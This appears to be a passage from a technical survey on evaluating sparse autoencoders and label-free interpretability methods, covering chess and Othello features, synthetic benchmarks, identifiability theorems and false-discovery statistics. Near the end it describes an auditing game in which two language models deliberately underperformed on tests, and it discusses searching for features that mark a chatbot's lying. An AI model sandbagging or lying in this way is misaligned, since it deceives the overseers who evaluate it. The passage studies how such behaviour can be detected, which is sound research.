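Coverage and reconstruction can differ widely. Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 400 of 1,000 positions, and an SAE has four features that each respond to that knight together with a different arrangement of pawns. Each feature is on in a separate 100 of the 400 positions, so it has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 score of 0.4. Coverage uses the best single feature, so the knight adds only 0.4 to its sum. Reconstruction uses all four features, which together identify the knight in all 400 positions. Karvonen and colleagues report many chess features that respond to configurations of this kind, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3.

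The best scores for the pieces on the board were as follows.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The large gap between the trained and random networks shows that the SAEs picked up something the networks had learned. This is good evidence that a method without labels can recover much of the board. The probes still did better on every measure, and Karvonen and colleagues infer from this that SAEs do not capture all the information in the activations. But low coverage exaggerates the loss, because much of the information that seems to be missing is spread over several features.

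SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good by the older measures, but the larger ones scored higher on the new measures, coverage and reconstruction. Part of this advantage may come from how these scores are calculated, because a larger dictionary offers more candidates for the best match.

Several scoring choices relied on findings from earlier probing. The features usually tracked pieces relative to the player about to move, as Nanda's probes had, so Karvonen and colleagues used only positions with white to move, where "white" and "mine" meant the same thing. If they had included both players' turns and kept absolute colours on the list, the same SAEs would have scored much lower. They also ignored chess pieces still on their starting squares. An SAE trained on the first layer, where the network has barely begun to represent the board, scored 0.52 on reconstruction with those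 pieces included and 0.01 without them.

On the strategic list, even linear probes scored only 0.68 on forks and 0.67 on pins, and the best SAE coverage was 0.38 and 0.33. The network may not represent forks linearly, or at all, so a low score could mean either that the SAE missed something or that there was nothing to find. High scores can also mislead. Coverage for whether the player to move still has a queen was 0.96 on the trained network and 0.93 on the random one, probably because the answer depends heavily on how long the game has lasted.

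### What the list leaves out

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their measures are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions" and that the list may omit important features or strategic ideas. An invented example shows the effect of such an omission. Suppose two SAEs are trained on an Othello network and graded against a list of four properties, but the network also uses a fifth that nobody listed, an unbroken line of the opponent's discs along one edge. The table gives the F1 score of each SAE's best feature for each property.

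| Property | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| c4 is mine | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d3 is mine | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| e6 is mine | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| f5 is mine | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Coverage of the four** | **0.70** | **0.70** |
| Line along the edge (unlisted) | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Both dictionaries have a coverage of 0.70, and B gets no credit for the edge feature. Adding the edge to the list lowers A's coverage to 0.58 and raises B's to 0.75. If A had a thousand extra features that correspond to nothing in the network, its coverage on either list would stay the same or go up, because the formula uses only the best match for each property. Coverage therefore gives no credit for an off-list finding, whether it is true or spurious. If A scored 0.71 on the original list, a researcher using coverage to choose between training methods would prefer A to B.

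This also happens with real features. Karvonen and colleagues inspected individual features and found one that responds when a rook threatens another piece, wherever the pieces stand. The list has no entry for this. Another feature responds to a knight on e2 or e7. They suggest that it represents an opponent's knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank, which is e7 when white is about to move and e2 when black is. Since the scoring used only white's turns, it would credit this feature as "black knight on e7" and miss the more general pattern.

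*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* describes a similar rook-threat feature in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. That study had no answer key, and its author picked the features to present by hand. It is mildly encouraging that two studies found the same concept, but people searching by hand are likely to notice features they can already name.

### From nine board features to tile stability

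An experiment from earlier in 2024, the starting point for *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025), had a much worse result. The experimenter trained a new Othello network and then an SAE with 1,024 features on its sixth layer. Linear probes could identify 180 board features, such as "e3 is empty" or "e3 is mine", with an AUROC above 0.9. Only nine of these had an SAE feature that also scored above 0.9. All nine distinguished empty squares from occupied ones, which is easy to do from the list of moves without working out which discs have changed colour.

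The count later rose to 33 when the experimenter tried earlier layers and gave the encoder and decoder separate weights. The network was also poorly trained, with about 5% of its predictions illegal. But another team had found similar results with SAEs on the sixth layer of Li and colleagues' original network, so the poor training was probably not the main cause.

The result of nine out of 180 and the coverage of 0.52 measure different things. The first is the number of features that pass a strict threshold in one small SAE. The second is a score that includes partial credit, and it comes from the best of more than 500 SAEs, each at least four times as large. With so many differences, the apparently large improvement can't be attributed to any one of them.

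The experiment also found a feature that matched none of the 180 board features on the list. It was strongest when five squares in a line all held white discs, and weaker but still active when the neighbouring line did. The experimenter recognised this pattern only by looking at the positions that activated the feature most. The experimenter did not examine most of the SAE's other features this way, so they may have been equally meaningful, or meaningless.

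Du and colleagues added *tile stability* to the list. A disc is stable if it cannot change colour for the rest of the game. They labelled stable discs in 104,000 positions, trained SAEs on all eight layers of an Othello network, and searched for features that predicted stability on a particular square with an AUROC above 0.8. Most of the matches were in layers 2 to 4. The best match, a layer 2 feature for a corner square, reached 0.95.

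Du and colleagues searched more layers than the nine-feature experiment covered, accepted weaker matches and tested for a new variable, stability. They call it a previously unexamined feature, which is fair for research on Othello-GPT. But they had defined stability and written a program to label it before they matched any feature to it. Without those labels, the SAE could have contained the same features without anyone connecting them to stability. In the terms used here, stability was therefore anticipated structure.

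The match is uncertain. A stable disc stays stable, so stable discs become more common as a game goes on, and a feature that responded to any late position might pass the threshold on many squares. One feature in layer 4 passed it on 26. A classifier that saw only the move number would have been a useful baseline. The labels may also contain errors. As described by Du and colleagues, the labelling rule counts any edge disc next to a stable disc as stable, with no mention of colour. That would include a white disc beside a black corner, which black could still capture by playing on its other side. Du and colleagues note that the results vary with the SAE's random seed, and that the features may detect simpler patterns that correlate with stability, such as particular arrangements of discs in corners or along edges.

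### Why SAEs lose when the concept is known

Researchers have run much larger comparisons on language models, and SAEs have generally performed worse than the alternatives. In one of two that Peng and colleagues discuss, Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained one classifier on the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B and another on SAE features from the same activations. The SAE classifier did not perform better, even when examples were scarce, labels were noisy or one answer was much more common than the other.

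Wu and colleagues started from 500 concepts and generated texts with and without each one. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression on the activations and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning also worked better than strengthening an SAE feature for making a model bring a given concept into its answers. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority.

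In all these tasks, the researcher names the concept at the start. Peng and colleagues give simple reasons to expect SAEs to struggle here. A classifier trained on an SAE's features has less information than one trained on the activations they came from. Developers also train language models to follow instructions, so it is hard to beat prompting as a way of getting a concept into the output. The board-game results fit this pattern, since the probes were trained with labels and did better.

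When the concept is an output, an SAE can supply a list of candidates short enough to search and varied enough to be useful. A researcher can rank them by how well they predict an outcome, describe the best ones in words, and then label the texts again without the SAE to test whether the descriptions predict the outcome. Peng and colleagues argue that an unreliable feature therefore matters less here, because the later test can catch a bad suggestion, while a detector built on the same feature would make mistakes.

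Peng and colleagues acknowledge two objections. Some researchers think that the most important problems, such as controlling a model's behaviour, involve known concepts. Others may find the division too neat, and the paper cites newer work in which SAEs steer models well when researchers choose the features carefully. Another difficulty is that the negative results come from hundreds of graded tasks, while the positive results include case studies, such as one in which a model chose a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Interventions support these findings, but there is no answer key to show what else the method missed.

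### Graded searches for unknown concepts

The positive half has some graded support. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested their method on synthetic datasets with known reference hypotheses. It beat the alternatives in F1 score, though the margin could be as small as 0.06. This is a fair test of "unknown" as Peng and colleagues define it, but the same five people wrote both papers.

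In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test, using images. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the activations of DINOv3, an image model, and compared the features with the object classes in ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes. The SAE's training did not use these labels. For 26.4% of the classes, at least one feature reached an average precision of at least 0.3. The figure was 7.9% for principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation in data, and 2.6% for k-means clustering. These two methods also work without labels, which makes this a better test of Peng and colleagues' claim than another comparison with probes.

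The grader still used the labels to find the best feature for each class. Someone who did not know that "toilet" was on the list would have had to pick that feature out of 16,384. Beattie and colleagues addressed this in a second experiment, on subspecies of *Heliconius* butterflies that mimic one another. They ranked every feature by how well it separated two subspecies:

$$\text{selectivity} = 2\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - 0.5\right|.$$

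Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of images of each subspecies. Ignoring ties, $U$ counts the pairs, with one image from each subspecies, in which the feature is stronger in the image of the first subspecies. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means chance. Features that matched known diagnostic markings consistently ranked near the top, although the only labels were the subspecies names. Beattie and colleagues call this "controlled rediscovery" and leave finding previously unknown phenomena to future work.

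*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) trains an SAE on a ten-class image dataset without any pictures of the tench, a fish, then tests whether any feature still detects it. The paper concludes that SAEs can potentially detect unseen concepts, and suggests that a concept with an unusually low score might be new. But the experimenters used tench images to select the matching feature. Scoring a concept requires examples of it, so this method could flag an unfamiliar concept on a list but could not identify one missing from the list.

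### Answer keys with nothing missing

One way to avoid incomplete lists is to generate the activations artificially, so that the designers know everything in them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) creates 16,384 feature directions in a 768-dimensional space and adds together a few dozen at a time. The SAEs receive only these sums. Some features occur much more often than others, some tend to occur together, and many belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can appear only with its general parent, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

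The best SAE design averaged an F1 score of about 0.88 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared each SAE feature with the true feature it matched most closely. Logistic regression probes, trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.974. Every feature in this data is a direction by construction, so the SAEs' errors can't be due to a network representing its concepts in some other way.

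In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report far worse results from a harder version, with 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions. They gave each SAE 3,200 features and set it to use the right number at a time. When all the true features were equally common, one design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them, but another, BatchTopK, recovered only three of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%. All four designs still explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, which might have been mistaken for success without the list of true features.

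The scores of 0.88 and 7% to 9% measure different things. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average over the SAE's features, which shows how accurate those features are. Korznikov and colleagues count over the true features, which shows how many the SAE found. In SynthSAEBench, the SAEs have 4,096 features for 16,384 true ones, so at least 12,288 true features have no SAE feature of their own, however accurate the SAE's features are. A discovery tool needs to do well on both measures. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, almost all the features the SAEs found were among the most common. This is discouraging for discovery if, as seems likely, people have already noticed many of the common patterns in a dataset and the unfamiliar ones are rarer.

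When the answer key is complete, any finding that matches no true feature is an error. But the benchmark then contains nothing that could surprise its designers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn of "unknown unknowns", phenomena in real networks that they did not think to include. The artificial directions also have no meaning, so the benchmark can't test whether anyone would interpret a feature correctly after finding it.

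Complete keys are also useful for checking other tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard suite for SAEs trained on language models. Two of them delete selected features and measure the effect on probes. Both could give an SAE a lower score the longer it trained. On synthetic data, one of the two ranked SAEs in roughly the reverse of their true order at some settings. The most reliable measure used probing tasks from 113 datasets, while an older version used five. A longer list of known concepts thus seems to give a steadier score, but the score still covers only known concepts, and even this measure did not reliably distinguish similar SAEs.

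In another check, on real language models, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. In one version, every feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These constrained SAEs scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, on an automatic test in which one language model describes each feature and a second uses the description to predict when the feature will be active. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's knowledge. The 0.8 limit leaves some room to learn, since a direction can still turn by about 37 degrees. Even so, a dictionary this close to its random start should not do almost as well if the tests measure how closely it matches the network's own features.

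How much this matters depends on what the researcher hopes to discover. Someone looking for words that attract readers to headlines can test each suggestion on new headlines, so a suggestion can be useful even if it came from a nearly random direction. Peng and colleagues' argument is strongest for this use. But someone who wants to know what the network has learned needs a causal check that the network uses the feature in its computation, and most of the scores in these benchmarks do not include one.

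## Mathematical limits on discovery without labels

A researcher without labels has to trust the method to find the right description of a network. That trust is not always justified, because many different descriptions can fit the same data equally well. Sparse autoencoders address this problem by assuming that only a few features are active at a time. How far we can trust their output depends on whether real activations meet that assumption and several related ones.

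### A theorem about hidden factors

The best-known result on this problem comes from Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Suppose a program draws one disc per picture, choosing its size and brightness at random, and a learner sees only the pictures. In a *disentangled* representation, one coordinate follows the size and another follows the brightness, while in an *entangled* one, changing the size alone changes every coordinate.

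More generally, let there be $d$ independent factors $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ with density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$, and let each observation $x$ depend on them. The theorem states that if $d > 1$, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ from the set of possible factor values onto itself for which

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j \text{ and almost all } u, \qquad P(f(z) \le u) = P(z \le u) \ \text{ for all } u.$$

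The condition on the derivatives means that every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every original factor. The other condition means that the new coordinates have the same joint distribution as the original factors. A second program could therefore draw $f(z)$ at random, undo $f$, and then proceed as before, and it would produce the same pictures equally often. A learner that sees only the pictures cannot tell which program made them, and any representation it learns must be entangled with respect to at least one of the programs.

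Two independent Gaussian variables show how this works. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now rotate the axes by an angle $\theta$:

$$z_1' = z_1\cos\theta - z_2\sin\theta, \qquad z_2' = z_1\sin\theta + z_2\cos\theta.$$

Rotation leaves distances unchanged, so the new pair has the same density and is still independent. At 45 degrees, the new coordinates are the difference and the sum of size and brightness, each divided by $\sqrt 2$. Any angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees mixes the two factors, so there are infinitely many alternative pairs.

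Most distributions change under rotation, but the theorem covers them too. We can stretch each factor until it is Gaussian, rotate, and then reverse the stretching. The result has the original distribution and still mixes the factors.

Locatello and colleagues point out that the task may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. The method then needs an assumption that narrows down the possible solutions. If the data don't satisfy that assumption, the method will return the wrong solution.

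### Choosing a model without labels

Locatello and colleagues also tested how well existing methods worked in practice. They used seven image datasets with known factors, which they withheld from the methods and used to check the results. All six methods were versions of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers, here ten, and rebuilds the image from them. Each version used a different technique to make the numbers capture separate factors. On each dataset, they trained every method with six settings and 50 random seeds per setting, for a total of more than 12,000 models.

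The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Runs with a bad setting and a lucky seed often beat runs with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

This would matter less if a researcher could recognise the good models, but scores that need no labels, such as how accurately a model rebuilds its images, did not reliably identify them. Locatello and colleagues then tried choosing the best setting on labelled data and using it elsewhere. The chosen setting did at least as well as a random one 80.7% of the time when only the random seed changed, 59.3% when the images changed, and 54.9% when both the images and the measure of disentanglement changed. Chance would give about 50%.

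So even when some of the models have separated the factors well, a researcher without labels may be unable to tell which ones. An evaluation hides this difficulty if it uses labels to choose the best of many runs and reports that one.

### How sparsity can single out one description

Suppose $z_1$ measures how much a text is about cats and $z_2$ how much it is about algebra. Most texts involve neither and very few involve both, so nearly all the points on a graph lie along the two axes. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the coordinates of a text about cats alone change from $(3, 0)$ to about $(2.1, 2.1)$, so describing it takes two non-zero numbers instead of one. A method that penalizes non-zero coordinates therefore selects the original axes.

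Dictionary learning, the older field from which SAEs come, applies this idea when there are more directions than dimensions. Write the activations as $h = Az$, where the columns of $A$ are the directions and the code $z$ has at most $K$ non-zero entries. If two such codes $z$ and $z'$ give the same $h$, then $A(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2K$ non-zero entries. The code is therefore unique if no combination of $2K$ or fewer directions cancels out. Theorists usually require a little more, that for some $\gamma > 0$

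$$\lVert Av \rVert_2 \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert_2 \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ non-zero entries}.$$

This is the *lower restricted isometry property*. It rules out combinations that nearly cancel, which would make the code very sensitive to noise.

An SAE has to learn the directions as well as the codes. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give conditions under which both are unique. They assume that a model represents every text exactly as $Az$, with $M$ directions that satisfy the isometry property. They also assume that the texts are *rich*, meaning that every combination of $K$ features occurs, in sufficiently varied strengths. The features, which they call *atomic*, are then unique apart from their order. Every exact dictionary needs at least $K$ features on some text, and one with fewer than $M$ directions needs at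 least $2K$ on some text.

In their illustration, someone whose window looks out on a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree". They would then need a second word to remove the sidewalk when describing a tree on its own. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient once the two sometimes appear apart.

Real SAEs are much smaller than the supposed full dictionary and rebuild activations imperfectly. A second theorem, which Peng, Kleinberg and Garg call the *recovery principle*, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which feature $i$ is active, with the features numbered from most to least common. Under similar conditions on the texts, a dictionary of size $m$ whose error is within a constant factor of the minimum recovers feature $i$ whenever

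$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j,$$

where $C$ depends on neither $m$ nor $M$. Common features therefore come first. If $p_i$ falls in proportion to $1/i^2$, the sum is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to $\sqrt m$. A dictionary 100 times as large would guarantee only ten times as many features. SAEs recovered a much larger share in simulations, so the bound is probably loose.

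Peng, Kleinberg and Garg verified their theoretical results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They then tested the predictions on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in each of five larger SAEs. Pairs of SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, pairs shared a median of 1% and a maximum of 15%.

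The theory also predicts that broad features lost as an SAE grows eventually return. In the smallest SAE for one of the models, a feature for the initial letter "a" was active for 96% of the inputs beginning with "ab". This fell to 24% with 2,048 features, because a separate feature had taken over most of these inputs, and rose to 95% with 131,072. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many features at a time as the largest one, so the limit on active features caused part of what had looked like an effect of dictionary size.

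These results are good evidence that SAE directions are not arbitrary. One of the models has 3,072 dimensions, where the cosine similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so matches at 0.7 can't be due to chance. The matches could still reflect a bias that all the SAEs share because they have the same design. The tests used finished text embeddings, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suggest testing activations inside language models next.

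### Where real activations may break the conditions

Much of the theory assumes how the data arise and then shows that a method recovers the true factors, as *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) observes. For example, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that one SAE training algorithm recovers every feature under a particular statistical model. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE's best solution is unique and correct if the true features are extremely sparse, but that full recovery isn't guaranteed otherwise. Nobody can set the sparsity of a trained model's features in advance, and that sparsity is hard to measure without knowing the features.

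Another difficulty is that two SAEs can agree on every direction and still disagree about what a text contains. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that such dictionaries exist. A small example shows the problem. Take three directions in a plane,

$$a_1 = (1, 0), \qquad a_2 = (0, 1), \qquad a_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1),$$

and allow two to be active at a time. Then

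$$(2, 1) = 2a_1 + a_2 = a_1 + \sqrt2\, a_3.$$

Both descriptions are exact and equally sparse. If $a_2$ stands for anger and $a_3$ for sarcasm, we can't tell from the mathematics whether the text is angry or sarcastic. The isometry property fails here because the three directions can cancel one another.

Nelson and colleagues identify several obstacles in ordinary SAEs. Most designs allow only positive feature values, so a dictionary often contains both a direction and its near opposite, and such pairs violate the standard conditions. Researchers know little about whether learned dictionaries otherwise satisfy those conditions. The encoder is also usually a single simple layer, which may be unable to find the best sparse code even when the dictionary is right. Nelson and colleagues changed the design to address these problems, and their SAEs were more stable and more accurate than the standard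 TopK type. They also showed that the isometry property only needs to hold for combinations of features that occur in the data, which is much easier to check than every possible combination.

### Different seeds, different features

If the conditions held and training worked perfectly, two SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights would learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that such SAEs often learn different ones. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, using the same texts in the same order. They then paired the features across the two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity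 of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were for a 131,000-feature SAE on the larger model Llama 3 8B.

The share of an SAE's features that appeared in no other run fell slowly as more SAEs were trained, and was still about 35% with nine seeds. Some of these features had clear interpretations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A single SAE is therefore likely to miss some interpretable features that another seed would have found.

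Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs diverge as they grow, whereas Peng, Kleinberg and Garg expect larger SAEs to recover a growing number of stable features. Both may be right, because the percentage of features that two SAEs have in common can fall while the number rises. In Paulo and Belrose's results, the features in common make up 42% of the smaller dictionary, or about 14,000 features, and 30% of the larger one, or about 39,000. The two dictionaries come from different language models, so this comparison is only an illustration.

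Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined the unshared features more closely. They trained 96 SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less often, and removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Their descriptions tended to concern surface details, such as fragments of words.

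The individual unstable features changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a given feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This is the rotation problem on a small scale, because the SAEs find the plane but the data don't strongly determine which set of directions they learn within it. Gerasimov and colleagues note that they haven't shown that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

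Comparing seeds is therefore a useful check that needs no labels, but it can't prove that features are correct, because a method could return the same arbitrary directions every time. An older SAE design in Gerasimov and colleagues' study had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately than a TopK SAE with about the same number of active features.

### Interpretable features in untrained networks

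An SAE can also find features that have nothing to do with what a network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on their activations. They scored a sample of the features with an automatic description test. In many settings, the random networks scored similarly to trained ones, especially in the larger models. As a control, they fed a trained network fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores were close to chance.

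A random network still receives real text, and it responds the same way each time the same word appears in the same context. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is already made up of many sparse elements, and that a random network preserves much of this structure or even adds to it. A feature that responds to the word "however" may therefore be accurate and easy to interpret without showing that the network learned anything from training.

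The features did differ in complexity. In random networks, most responded to one word or a few. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. The standard scores didn't reflect this difference. The board-game SAEs, by contrast, had much better coverage on trained networks than on random ones, probably because little of the board can be read directly from a list of moves.

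Gerasimov and colleagues found that comparing SAEs trained with different seeds can expose what interpretability scores miss. When they trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply, but the feature descriptions could still score highly.

### When the most prominent feature is the wrong one

A structure can be real, stable and used by the network without being what the researcher wanted to find. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed this for contrast-consistent search, a method designed to identify a language model's knowledge without labels for what is true.

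The method turns a question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then trains a probe $p$ on the model's activations for the two versions, $x^+$ and $x^-$, to minimise the sum over all questions of

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term requires the probabilities of a statement and its opposite to add up to one. The second discourages the probe from giving both a probability of one half. Burns and colleagues, who invented the method, hoped that little in a model besides its knowledge would be this consistent.

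Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can achieve zero loss by representing any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. The first term of the loss is then $[h - h]^2 = 0$, and the second is zero because one of the two probabilities is always zero. The property could be whether the answer is yes, or whether the question has an even number of letters. The property the probe learns depends on what stands out in the activations and on the details of training.

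The label-free methods did well at judging whether film reviews were positive or negative until Farquhar and colleagues planted distractions, adding "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews then fell to 50%, which is chance. Two standard methods, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, now separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts. Contrast-consistent search did the same for many of its random seeds, sometimes with 100% accuracy.

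In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The methods predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. In another, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and the model had to classify a new text before she had commented on it. Nearly half the probes from contrast-consistent search predicted her wrong answer, though the other two methods were mostly accurate. A classifier trained with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained information about the right answer.

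Farquhar and colleagues doubt some researchers' argument that a model would contain so few truth-like features that people could list them all and choose the right one. Representing the beliefs of many groups and individuals helps a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs may be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. Even the name "Alice's opinion" is uncertain, because the feature might instead detect whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt.

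The Banana experiment was a partial success as a test of discovery. The methods found a real distinction that nobody had labelled, but it was not the one the researchers wanted. A search therefore needs a criterion of relevance as well as a way of finding structure. A researcher might look only for features that predict a certain outcome, change the model's output when removed, or appear in the trained network but not in a random one. Such criteria narrow the search without specifying in advance what it will find.

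### How many matches to expect by chance

Even with a good criterion, a wide search produces false matches. If a researcher compares $N$ features with $S$ possible stories, and an unrelated feature matches a given story with probability $\alpha$, the expected number of false matches is

$$N \times S \times \alpha.$$

Suppose a researcher has 20 transcripts from a chatbot, ten in which it lied and ten in which it was honest. She searches an SAE with 131,072 features for one that marks lying. Assume for simplicity that every feature is active in exactly ten transcripts and is unrelated to lying. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten transcripts from 20, and only one of them picks out all the lies. She should expect $131{,}072 / 184{,}756 \approx 0.7$ perfect matches by chance.

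If she also accepts features that miss one lie and wrongly flag one honest transcript, another $10 \times 10 = 100$ choices count as matches. The expected number rises to

$$131{,}072 \times \frac{101}{184{,}756} \approx 72.$$

She would have about 72 apparent lie detectors, each at least 90% accurate on her data and all worthless. If she were not looking for lying in particular and would have accepted any of 50 such explanations, the expected number of apparent detectors would be about 3,600.

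Fresh data removes most of these. If she tests the 72 features on 20 new transcripts by the same standard, the expected number of features that pass is only about 0.04. She has to choose the features and settle on her explanation of them before looking at the new transcripts, because changing either afterward would restart the search.

Dictionary size can also affect published scores in this way. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that one reason their partly random SAEs did almost as well on probing as fully trained ones is that, with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

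Statisticians can limit the share of a search's findings that are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies one method for doing this, called knockoffs, to SAEs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that keeps its correlations with the other features but has no link of its own to the outcome. The number of knockoffs a search selects estimates how many original features it selected by mistake.

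Strict standards make rare features especially hard to confirm. Keeping the expected number of false matches among 131,072 features to 0.05 requires a test that each feature has less than a 1 in 2.6 million probability of passing by chance. In a large collection with equal numbers of lies and honest answers, a feature active in $n$ transcripts has a probability of about $1/2^n$ of appearing only in lies by chance. To meet the threshold, it would have to appear in at least 22 transcripts, all of them lies. A feature that occurs in one of every thousand transcripts would therefore take about 22,000 transcripts to confirm.

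## Blind searches for a planted behaviour or flaw

The researcher who looked for a feature that marks lying could not be sure that one existed. Suppose that only one SAE in a hundred contains a real lie detector, and that a real one always passes her tests. After the second round she expects 0.01 real detectors and 0.04 false ones, so a feature that survives has about a 20% chance of being real. Now suppose a colleague has built a lie detector into the model and told her so. She now expects one real detector and 0.04 false ones, so a surviving feature has about a 96% chance of being real. Her data and tool are the same in both cases, and the chance is higher only because she knows there is a detector to find.

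In a blind search, the searcher knows that something was planted and usually knows what kind of thing to look for, so it makes sense to keep looking until something turns up and to submit the best guess even if the evidence for it is weak. Auditors who can't be sure that a model has a flaw need much stronger evidence. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 auditing game with five language models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests while the other three were harmless decoys. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

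### Shortcuts in image classifiers

Image classifiers often learn shortcuts. A network trained to detect arthritis in X-rays may rely on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image if the tag was correlated with the disease in its training data. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether an engineer who knew nothing about such a tag could use explanation tools to discover the problem.

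They planted the shortcuts themselves. In one dataset, a network had to sort X-rays of hands by age group, and they pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children before puberty. Other networks learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They repeated the tests with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut to class $j$, they took images that it had placed in other classes, added the signal, and measured how often its prediction $\hat y$ changed to $j$:

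$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\hat y(x \text{ with signal}) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big).$$

A network counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all of them.

Adebayo and colleagues tested three families of tools. Feature attribution produces a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most to a prediction. Concept activation measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with examples. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

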